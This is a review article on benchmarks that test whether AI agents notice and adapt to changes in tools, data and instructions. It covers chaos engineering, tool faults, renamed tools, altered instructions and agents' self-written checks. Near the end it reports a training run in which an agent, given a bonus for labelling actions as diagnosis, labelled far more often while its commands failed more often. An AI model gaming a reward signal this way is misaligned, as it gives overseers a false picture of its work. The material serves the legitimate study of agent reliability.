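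1. Choose a measurement that describes the system's normal behaviour, or steady state.
2. Predict that it will stay the same in a control group and an experimental group.
3. Introduce a realistic event, such as a server crash, in the experimental group.
4. Look for a difference between the groups.

Netflix's main measurement is how many people start a video each second. To test whether viewers can do without the bookmark service, which remembers where each person stopped watching, engineers could make it fail for a small share of users and compare them with a group for whom it still works. If the software falls back on starting each video from the beginning, as it should, both groups will start videos at about the same rate.

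That is a good result for Netflix, since people can still watch. But the fallback also hides the failure from the main measurement. So the engineers also watch internal measurements, such as processor load and the time each request takes, and may stop an experiment early if these look wrong.

Basiri and colleagues recommend choosing events from past outages. They also recommend repeating the experiments automatically, because Netflix's engineers change the system hundreds of times a day and old results soon become unreliable. Their third recommendation is to experiment on the live system. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on the method, found fewer sources that covered live experiments than steady state or realistic events, so this advice seems less popular. A simulated environment is also safer for an agent that can spend money or delete files.

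### Scoring detection and lead time

Suppose a team runs a monitored agent 300 times. The team makes a harmful change in 100 runs, a harmless change in another 100, and no change in the rest. In the runs with a harmful change, the team compares when the monitor raises an alarm with when the agent makes its first error.

| Alarm | Runs | Lead time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Well before the first error | 20 | 5 |
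| Shortly before it | 25 | 2 |
| Just after it | 15 | −1 |
| Well after it | 20 | −4 |
| Never | 20 | None |

The monitor detected the change in 80 of 100 runs, but only 45 alarms came early enough to prevent an error. The median lead time of the 80 alarms is two steps. If the team counts a missed change as worse than any late alarm, the median over all 100 runs is minus one step. The median over all runs is fairer, because a monitor could improve the median over alarms alone by raising no alarm in difficult cases.

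The monitor also raises an alarm in five of the 100 unchanged runs, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. It raises 30 alarms in the runs with a harmless change, which the team should report separately because something did change. In practice, these alarms could outnumber the useful ones. If nine in ten real changes are harmless, 1,000 changes will produce 80 alarms about harmful changes and 270 about harmless ones, so only 23 per cent of the alarms will concern a harmful change. With 100 runs per group, all the rates are fairly uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 71 to 87 per cent for the detection rate and 2 to 11 per cent for the false alarm rate.

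The same method can measure whether the agent itself detects the change. In place of the alarm, the team records the agent's first response to the change, such as checking a page again, asking the user or stopping. It has to count these responses in the unchanged runs too, because an agent that rechecks everything at every step would otherwise seem to detect every change.

### What a success rate can hide

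Most tests of agents report only how often the agent completes its task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure robustness as a ratio:

R = min(accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1)

Suppose a customer-service agent completes 90 of 100 tasks, and then the delivery fee in its database switches from euros to cents. Only ten tasks involve the fee, and the agent used to get them all right but now gets them all wrong. It therefore completes 80 tasks, and R is 0.89, which looks high even though the agent failed every task the change affected. Because R compares averages, any tasks the agent newly gets right would also offset some of these failures. Comparing the two versions task by task avoids both problems.

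An agent that calls every tool may get the right answer without noticing which tools have become unreliable. In Ye's test, frontier models kept calling the reliable group of tools alongside the others after the switch.

### Tools that fail

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general research tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They injected tool faults with a probability of 20 per cent and, in separate tests, changed data formats and names or reworded the instructions. Most models scored close to the maximum on the tool-fault and format tests. Scores varied much more between models on the reworded instructions.

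The scores for faults may be high because the test is lenient. If each attempt independently has a 20 per cent chance of failing, three attempts in a row will all fail less than 1 per cent of the time, so an agent can nearly always succeed just by retrying. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they inject are only some of those that agents meet in practice.

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a harsher test in which each tool call has a 40 per cent chance of a fault, with at most five faults per task. Of the nine kinds of fault, six produce a visible problem, such as a timeout or a server error, and three silently return partial, outdated or wrong data. Across seven models and ten sets of tasks, the success rate fell in 69 of 70 combinations. The largest fall was 46.7 percentage points, when the small model Qwen3-4B went from 71.9 to 25.2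 per cent on a set of retail tasks.

The size of these falls depends heavily on the fault rate. On another set of retail tasks, the same model completed about 64 per cent without faults, 53 per cent when one call in 20 was at risk of a fault, and 22 per cent at the standard rate.

*Bench2Robust* also controls what the agent must do to recover. In some tasks retrying works, in others the agent must switch tools, and in others no tool works and it should stop. Without this control, a lucky retry can look like good judgement. But the test never injects more than two random faults in a row on one tool, so where retrying works, an agent can get past any visible fault by calling the tool three times, without understanding what went wrong. The main results also leave out the tasks where no tool works, because the original benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly.

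Advice about recovery helped with visible faults but not with all the silent ones. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B notes on which faults were usually temporary, which tools to try instead and when to stop. Its success rate rose from 6 to 31 per cent in runs with server errors. In runs with wrong data it fell from 34 to 29 per cent, presumably because the model had no sign that it needed the advice.

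Retrying is useless if the tool has changed permanently. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) therefore includes both random failures and lasting changes, and hides what each tool does so the agent has to discover it by experiment.

### Tools with new names

An agent that performs well with familiar tools may understand them, or may only have memorised their names. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart by replacing the tools' names with synonyms or meaningless symbols in 16 simulated environments, while keeping the detailed descriptions. Some of the models had trained on recordings of a stronger model using the original tools. The table gives scores on WebShop, a shopping task.

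| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-14B, trained on recordings | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |

The general-purpose models serve as a control for difficulty. Their scores changed little or improved with synonyms, so the new names had not made the task much harder, and AgentLM's collapse probably came from its training. With symbols, GPT-5 mini collapsed as well, so those names may have made the task harder. Gu and colleagues conclude that in most environments the new names don't make the tasks uniformly harder, but a team should check this for each task and each kind of renaming.

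The failed runs support the explanation that trained agents rely on old names. When "click" became "press", one agent kept trying to click even after the environment reported that only "find" and "press" were valid. To measure this habit, the researchers made each tool available under both its old and its new name. For each task they calculated (calls to the old name + 1) / (calls to the new name + 1), then took the geometric mean over all tasks, where a value of 1 means no preference. If an agent makes seven old calls and one new call in one task, and three of each in another, the ratios are 4 and 1 and the result is 2.

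In a household task where both old and new names were available, a trained AgentLM model scored 15.5 on preference for the old names, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.96. On WebShop, the AgentLM models scored about 1, although their success rates had collapsed there. Preferring the old names is evidently different from being unable to manage without them.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, gave the agent outdated instructions. In their benchmark, ToolQA-D, the prompt always describes the original tools, while the server runs versions whose names, parameters and response formats GPT-4 has altered. The table gives the percentage of easy questions each model answered correctly.

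| Model | Original tools | First set of changes | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the original tools | 70.2 | 37.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the first set of changes | 66.7 | 66.2 | 61.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no extra training | 65.2 | 63.5 | 60.2 |

The small model did poorly with new tools when it had practiced only with the original ones, but practicing with changed tools made it perform as well as a much larger model. However, some of the server's error messages state that a tool is obsolete and recommend its replacement. The test therefore partly measures whether an agent can follow such a message, which is easier than noticing a change without help.

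Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, compared a smaller and a larger change to the tools agents used for the same household tasks. The smaller change renamed 13 tools, and the larger one also merged them into five. Agents trained with only one-line tool descriptions performed well with the original tools, but their success fell drastically after the larger change.

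### Wrong or missing instructions

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models by altering the information they receive. Each test changes the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the tool descriptions by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or inserting an error. These four targets and three alterations give 12 kinds of change. A language model checks that each altered task can still be solved, for instance because a simulated user will supply missing information when the agent asks.

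On 25 tasks from banking, consulting and law, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0, a relative loss of 21.8 per cent. On 25 tasks that use ordinary office and web software, it fell from 25.0 to 18.4, a relative loss of 26.4 per cent. On the professional tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 85.5 to 80.6, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell from 88.0 to 47.0.

The averages are more reliable than the results for single models, because each model attempted each original task only once. With 25 software tasks, one different outcome changes a model's original score by four points, which is more than Claude Opus 5's entire drop of 3.7 points on those tasks, from 32.0 to 28.3.

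In a closer study of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, false tool descriptions reduced success by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for adding a fake tool and 5.3 for removing a real one. One false description claimed that a program for reading files could open only certain file types. The program still worked, so no error message revealed the mistake. This is a plausible explanation for the larger drop, but the samples are tiny. The 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four tasks out of 19, and each smaller drop is a net loss of one task.

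Xu and colleagues also read the reasoning in 30 DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs that failed after a change, although the original runs had succeeded. In 27 of them, the reasoning contained no mention that anything might be wrong, and in two it contained a passing doubt. In the remaining run, the model identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. None of the reasoning contained any suspicion that the model's instructions or tools had been altered.

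This is direct evidence about whether the model notices a change, which most tests lack. But 27 in 30 is not the rate at which the model misses changes, because the sample leaves out every run in which it noticed a change and recovered. Some of the 30 runs may also have failed by chance, and a model can have doubts that it doesn't write down.

### Realism and training

Chaos engineers can choose events from their own outages, but most of the changes in these agent tests are invented. GPT-4 wrote those in ToolQA-D, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote those in *AgentPerturb*, and *Bench2Robust* acknowledges that its faults are simulated, not taken from real incidents. The best evidence that such changes are realistic is still the partial match that Chattopadhyay and colleagues found between their invented edits and real changelogs. Real incidents can also be messier than a test that changes one thing at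 a time, as the caching bug in Claude Code was.

A test can also exaggerate the danger by choosing changes that are certain to matter. Singh and colleagues find an assumption behind a successful run and then break it. This finds weaknesses efficiently but doesn't estimate how often real changes would expose them.

Agents trained on injected changes may learn to handle only the kinds they practise. In ToolQA-D, the second set of changes was new to the trained model, but GPT-4 had written both sets in the same way. In *Bench2Robust*, training on retail tasks raised Qwen3-4B's success by 6.3 points on new retail tasks with faults. The gain was 2.7 points on airline tasks, 1.5 on a separate benchmark of tool calls, and too small to distinguish from noise on telephone support. The tests all used the same nine kinds of fault, so even a new subject removed most of the benefit. A developer who trains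 on injected changes should keep some entire kinds of change for the final test.

### Recording when an agent notices

Most of these tests can't be used to calculate lead times like those in the scoring example, because they don't record when the agent noticed the change. Many also make the change before the run begins, so the agent never sees the earlier version for itself.

| Test | When the change arrives | Evidence of noticing |
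|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Faults during the run | None |
| Gu and colleagues | Before the run | Calls to old names |
| ToolQA-D | Before the run | None |
| *AgentPerturb* | Before the run | Written doubts in 30 failed runs |
| *Bench2Robust* | During the run | How often the agent gave up, in training |
| *EnvOS* | After the agent has read the old value | Return visits to the source |

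*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) records when participants report a change. Participants first explore a small simulated world for as long as they like. They then enter an altered version and report the earliest step at which it behaves differently from the original, with a penalty for reporting too early. Across 43 worlds, 517 people did substantially better than five frontier models on a set of tasks that included this one. However, the participants know that they are looking for a change, and *BlindToChange* found that agents do much better when asked about changes.

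An unannounced test could record when evidence of the change first reached the agent. Suppose a clinic session moves to a new location at step 12, the agent reopens the page at step 20, and it corrects its plan at step 23. The detection delay is 11 steps, eight before the agent saw the new location and three after. Checking the page more often would shorten the first part of the delay, but the agent would have to use the evidence better to shorten the rest. In this test the agent gets no sign of the move until it looks again, so the test mainly measures whether the agent has a habit of checking. A test in which a fee suddenly becomes a hundred times larger instead measures whether the agent can recognise that something is wrong.

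## Whether agents notice that their surroundings have changed

An agent may fail after a change because it never encountered evidence of the change, ignored the evidence, or understood the change but couldn't work around it. A success rate alone can't distinguish these cases. In September 2026, Singh and colleagues tried to separate them in agents that work in a terminal, typing commands to edit files, install software and run programs. They used a program called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) to break an assumption behind a successful run, then followed the agents' responses step by step.

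### How AGNI builds a changed task

Suppose an agent saves its results in a folder called /workspace. The instructions don't guarantee write access to this folder, but the agent's successful run depended on it. AGNI makes the folder read-only and leaves the instructions and scoring unchanged. The agent can still succeed if it restores its write access.

AGNI uses GPT-5.5 for every step that needs a language model:

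1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if all eight attempts fail.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as a writable /workspace.
3. It proposes changes that would each break one of these assumptions, then builds the changed environment and writes a new reference solution for it.
4. AGNI runs the old and new reference solutions in the changed environment. It keeps the change only if the old one fails and the new one works.
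5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times with no hint about the change. At least one attempt must succeed, every successful attempt must deal with the change legitimately, and none may try to cheat the tests.

Other models rarely solved a changed task in a way that avoided the broken assumption. Across seven models, between 90.7 and 99.0 per cent of runs on changed tasks used the component that AGNI had altered. The fifth step gives GPT-5.5 an advantage, because AGNI discards every changed task that GPT-5.5 can't solve. But the changes target assumptions from GPT-5.5's own runs.

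### What the changes cost

Let P_base be the share of original tasks that an agent completes, P_novel the share of changed tasks, and P_disc the share of changed tasks when the instructions describe the change but not how to handle it. Singh and colleagues define three measures:

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

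If an agent completes 90 per cent of the original tasks, 60 per cent of the changed ones, and 81 per cent of the changed ones when it knows about the change, the gap is 30 points and the gain is 21 points. The recovery fraction is the gain divided by the gap, or 70 per cent.

The researchers used 140 pairs of tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2, with five attempts at each task. The table gives success rates in per cent on the original and changed tasks.

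| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
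| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Success on the original tasks is a poor predictor of success after a change. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by five points on the original Endless Terminals tasks but trailed it by 12 on the changed ones. The adaptation gap can also be misleading, because a model that solves few of the original tasks can drop only a few points. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 dropped about 14 points and Kimi-2.6 about 12, but this was two-thirds of Mistral's original successes and only a sixth of Kimi's.

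Telling the agents about the change recovered 71.7 per cent of the gap on average on Endless Terminals, ranging from 59.2 to 82.1 per cent across models. An agent told about a change at the start can plan around it, while one that discovers it halfway has to find the cause and redo some of its work within a limit of 32 turns. The 71.7 per cent is therefore not the share of lost tasks in which agents failed to notice the change.

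### From seeing a change to dealing with it

To find where the runs went wrong, the researchers divided the response to a change into stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | In the /workspace example |
|---|---|---|
| Interacted | A command uses the changed component | The agent tries to save a file |
| Observed | The terminal shows evidence of the change | An error message appears |
| Recognised | The agent treats the evidence as unexpected | It remarks that saving should have worked |
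| Diagnosed | It identifies the cause well enough to respond | It finds that the folder is read-only |
| Revised | A new method overcomes the obstacle | It restores write access and saves the file |

A program detected the first stage by matching commands, and GPT-5.5 judged the other stages from the agent's written reasoning, commands and results. As agents, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often on Endless Terminals but responded very differently.

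| Share of runs on changed tasks (%) | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5 | 47.1 |
| Repeated a failed approach at least once | 9.8 | 40.7 |

Most of Grok's shortfall evidently arose after it had recognised that something was wrong. But a run counts as revised only if the new method works, so Grok didn't necessarily carry on as before in the other 52.9 per cent. An agent that investigates an error has already changed its behaviour, even if its repair fails. The later stages therefore measure skill at repair as well as noticing. The settings also differed, with GPT-5.5 running at high reasoning effort and Grok without extended reasoning.

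Diagnosing a change before revising their strategy seems to help agents complete the task. GPT-5.5 completed it 96 per cent of the time when it revised after a diagnosis, compared with 68 per cent when it revised without one. For Grok the figures were 64 and 20 per cent, and the other five models showed the same pattern. Part of the difference may arise because a change that is easy to diagnose is also easy to fix.

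Even a strong model can detect a problem without resolving it. One task was to count the errors and warnings in some log files, but AGNI had stored the files in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search found none. In one run, GPT-5.5 identified the zeros as suspicious and repeated the search, but still reported them. In another run, the weaker GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and counted correctly.

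The success rates come from test scripts, but the stage rates depend on the judge. The judge knew what had changed and whether each run had succeeded, which could have biased its reading of the steps in between, although it was instructed not to infer a stage from the outcome. It could see only the reasoning that a model wrote down. The judge was also GPT-5.5, one of the models being judged. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may not remove every such bias. The broad contrast between GPT-5.5 and Grok is still credible, because the test scripts also show a large difference, with GPT-5.5 completing 74.5 per cent of the changed tasks and Grok 35.5 per cent.

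### Evidence that agents pass over

Agents do much worse with unexpected information that they could ignore than with a change that stops their work, such as a folder becoming read-only. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's own folder. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, it was a command described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

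Agents saw the file in 79 to 81 per cent of the Terminal-Bench runs but opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 per cent. On AppWorld, they saw the command in more than 90 per cent of runs but used it in fewer than 7 per cent. One model, gpt-oss-120b, saw it in 97.5 per cent of runs and used it in 0.5 per cent.

Agents that left a planted answer alone seem to have done so through inattention rather than because they thought they shouldn't use it. Engländer and colleagues had a language model, GLM-4.7, label the reasoning that followed each sighting, and they checked 50 of the labels by hand. It found no run in which an agent suspected a trap, and few in which an agent said it preferred its own approach. In the AppWorld runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the command but didn't use it, the agent never mentioned it in 78 per cent and mentioned it without planning to use it in another 21 per cent. When the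 researchers asked the agent, just after it had seen the file, to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant, use rose from 37 to 53 per cent.

The planted solutions were there from the start, so this experiment measures attention to the unexpected, not detection of a change. It may still help to explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash did well in one test and badly in another. The model had the smallest adaptation gap of the seven tested on Endless Terminals, where a change can block the agent's progress with an error. False information seldom produces an error message, and when Xu and colleagues altered the information given to the same model, its score on professional tasks nearly halved. Most of the failed runs they read contained no sign of doubt.

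### More reasoning, and training on changed tasks

More reasoning often helps, though not always. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's effort from low to high increased its success on changed Endless Terminals tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent and cut its adaptation gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. For GPT-OSS-120B, success rose from 22.2 to 35.3 per cent, but the gap shrank only from 52.8 to 48.9 points because the model also improved on the original tasks. Kimi-2.6's success peaked at 74.7 per cent at medium effort and fell to 70.8 per cent at high effort. In Engländer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-OSS-120B used the planted file in 11 per cent of runs at low effort and 37 per cent at high effort.

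Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded runs for passing a task's tests. Each training set had 8,000 tasks, and they evaluated the model on tasks it had not seen.

| Training | Success on original tasks (%) | Success on changed tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 |
| Ordinary tasks, while also learning to predict the terminal's output | 68.7 | 26.3 |
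| Half ordinary and half changed tasks, unrelated to each other | 56.2 | 27.6 |
| The same tasks in original and changed form | 59.8 | 29.5 |
| The same pairs, with the agent naming the purpose of each action | 64.3 | 37.9 |

Ordinary training mainly improved performance on ordinary tasks, so the adaptation gap grew from 29 to 46 points. Replacing half the training tasks with changed ones more than doubled success on changed tasks, with almost no loss on the original ones. In the last row, the agent had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

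Training a model to predict the terminal's output on only ordinary tasks helped nearly as much as training one on changed tasks. This fits an argument in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that current agents explore by varying what they try, without keeping and updating a predictive model of their surroundings. An agent that doesn't predict what a command will return has little basis for recognising an unexpected result. But the prediction-trained model still had a gap of 42 points, so prediction alone didn't make it adapt.

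Rewarding the agent for appearing to diagnose failures made it perform worse. In one variant, it earned a small bonus for trying new fixes after a failure, provided it had first labelled an action as diagnosing or revising. With the bonus, it used one of those labels soon after 88 per cent of failures, up from 32 per cent. But the share of commands that failed rose from 17 to 41 per cent, and success on changed tasks fell from 37.9 to 25.1 per cent.

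The gains from training on changed tasks may also be narrow, because AGNI produced the changes for both training and evaluation. On changed TB-Lite tasks, which come from a different collection, success rose only from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent. Engländer and colleagues tried three other kinds of training, including one that removed files during a run and put them back later. None made agents more likely to use the planted solutions. Engländer and colleagues trained their models to imitate selected runs, whereas Singh and colleagues used trial and error. Nobody has tested whether this explains the different results.

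### Looking before running into a change

The agents in AGNI mostly discover a change when it causes a problem. This does little harm when a file fails to save, but much more when a command fails after hours of work or when the agent has already sent a payment. An agent could instead check its assumptions first by looking up the installed version of a program, rereading a tool's description or making a harmless trial call. In the /workspace example, it could create and delete an empty file before starting the real work.

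Some agents make such checks early and then stop. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (February 2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had five models play a puzzle on a grid. The agent sees only nearby squares and must collect three keys and leave through a door. It can spend energy to see further or reveal hidden squares. Conditions such as the weather shift every 25 steps, and the agent jumps to another square every 50 steps. After step 100, its movements can become less reliable or its checks can use more energy.

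GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 3 models won between 34 and 50 per cent of games on the smallest grid and between 26 and 38 per cent on the largest. Qwen3-235B won one game in 150. The four stronger models made most of their paid checks in the first few steps and almost none after that, although the game's log recorded shifts and the models had been told that the world could change.

Stopping the checks may have been reasonable, since they used energy and the agent had already seen part of the map. GPT-5 mini checked the most at the start and won in the fewest steps, but it didn't win the most games. The stronger models' successful games lasted only 23 to 85 steps on average, depending on the model and the grid, so most of those games probably ended before the change at step 100. The study shows when agents checked, but not whether checking again would have helped.

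Newer models still vary widely in how much they check. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) gives agents a series of cases, each with four possible actions. A hidden rule determines the best action from a few of the case's details. To learn the rule, the agent can send as many test cases of its own as it likes. Partway through, the rule changes without notice, so that one relevant detail stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third begins to count in the opposite direction. The table gives averages per episode for four of the eight models. Accuracy runs from 0 for random choices to 100 for perfect ones.

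| Model | Test cases sent | Old test cases repeated after the change | Score for identifying the change (0–100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 10.3 | 64 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99 | 7.0 | 48 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 113 | 16.0 | 45 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23 | 0.7 | 10 | 35 |

An agent can probe for a change by repeating an old test case, but GPT-6 Luna did this less than once per episode on average. DeepSeek repeated the most cases and still identified the change less well than Gemini, so an agent also has to choose informative cases and interpret the results. The score for identifying the change also depends on how well the agent had learned the old rule. When the change was removed, accuracy rose by 6.2 points on average but hardly at all for GPT-6 Sol, whose main difficulty was evidently learning the original rule.

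Agents that search the web often fail to check facts that may have changed. In *BlindToChange*, one request is for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword. Tony Hoare was an obvious choice until his death in March 2026. Across eight models, median accuracy on requests of this kind was lower than on direct questions about whether the person was alive, by 40.5 points at low reasoning effort and 27.5 points at high effort. Most of these failures occurred because the model never searched. GPT-5.4, for example, made no search for 58.5 per cent of such requests at low effort, compared with 2.5 per cent at high effort. The researchers kept only requests for which the model always recommended the dead person when it couldn't search, so everyday failure rates are probably lower.

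A hint in the task may be enough to make a strong model check for changes. Claude Opus 5 failed Kadu and colleagues' clinic test all 16 times without extra help. They also tested insurance claims in which the reimbursement limit changes after the agent has read it. Without help, Opus 5 approved the right amount in all ten claims, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Showing the current policy again at the approval step raised Sonnet 5's result to nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to five. The insurance instructions refer to the policy in force at the time of approval, and the clinic instructions contain no similar phrase, which may explain why Opus 5 checked only in the insurance test.

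### Programs that check on the agent's behalf

A separate program can also check each action before it takes effect. *StateMirror* (2026) describes one for coding agents that extracts the assumptions in a proposed action, such as which packages, files and tools exist, and tests them without altering anything. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a checker on 9,930 terminal commands for 482 tools. The checker caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 per cent of the valid ones.

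That false alarm rate is high for an agent that rarely makes mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 commands are invalid, the checker catches about 19 of them and also flags 98 valid ones. All the false alarms came from checking command options against each tool's help text, which can be incomplete. Checking only the command's grammar and whether the program exists caught half the errors with no false alarms. A team could block commands that fail either of those two checks and ask the agent to reconsider commands that fail only the options check. No check of this kind would have helped with the log files in the new encoding, because the search command was valid.

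### Alarms that agents write for themselves

Some agents write a program for a recurring job and leave it to run alone, which is faster and cheaper than calling a language model at every step. The agent can then notice a change only if something in the program calls it back. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, November 2026) asked agents to include checks on whatever their programs relied on. It then changed the environment and counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its original performance. The table covers programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using GPT-6.1 Sol. The last column gives results for a simple rule that raises an alarm when successes fall below half their normal number.

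| Job | Failures missed by the program's own checks (%) | Failures missed by the simple rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 52 | 7 |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 55 | 9 |
| Adding and removing servers as demand changes | 64 | 8 |
| Daily reports in AppWorld | 89 | Not possible |
| Craftax, a survival game | 0 | 25 |

The simple rule has an advantage because it nearly restates the definition of failure, but the agents could have written such a rule themselves. Their checks concerned details of how the job worked. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and one program checked that the number on board rose by one when the submarine reached a diver. After the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test and no alarm went off, even though rescues fell to zero.

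When the researchers called Codex back without saying what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, and all such failures in the server and report jobs. Given unlabelled records afterwards, it also identified the change in all 120 failing Seaquest episodes it examined and raised no false alarms on the unchanged ones. By contrast, Grok-4.20 in the AGNI tests usually recognised the change but often couldn't repair the damage.

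Codex wrote programs that missed far fewer failures after a paragraph added to its instructions explained that it would be called back only if a check failed. The share of failures missed fell from 69 to 6 per cent in Seaquest and from 95 per cent to zero in AppWorld. The new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening, but they also raised an alarm in 10 per cent of unchanged episodes. The AppWorld programs compared the answers to separate requests, because a program there gets no indication of whether its report is correct. With the same paragraph added, three open models still missed between 84 and 100 per cent of failures in AppWorld.

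The exact percentages are uncertain. Only six Kangaroo programs and four server programs by Codex had checks, and the Seaquest figure of 52 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 32 to 71.

To estimate how much performance is lost when programs fail to report a change, Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day runs of failing Seaquest programs in which the change came in the first few days. Without repair, the programs achieved 35 per cent of their normal results over the ten days. They achieved 46 per cent when their own checks prompted Codex to make repairs, and 81 per cent when the prompt came from an outside monitor that had learned the normal range of the program's records. Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer while keeping the programs' own checks raised the 46 per cent by only one percentage point.

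The outside monitor also raised an alarm after more than half of the changes that did not break a program. It was still the better choice in the server job as long as the loss from one repair session was less than the gain from 3.7 days of successful work.
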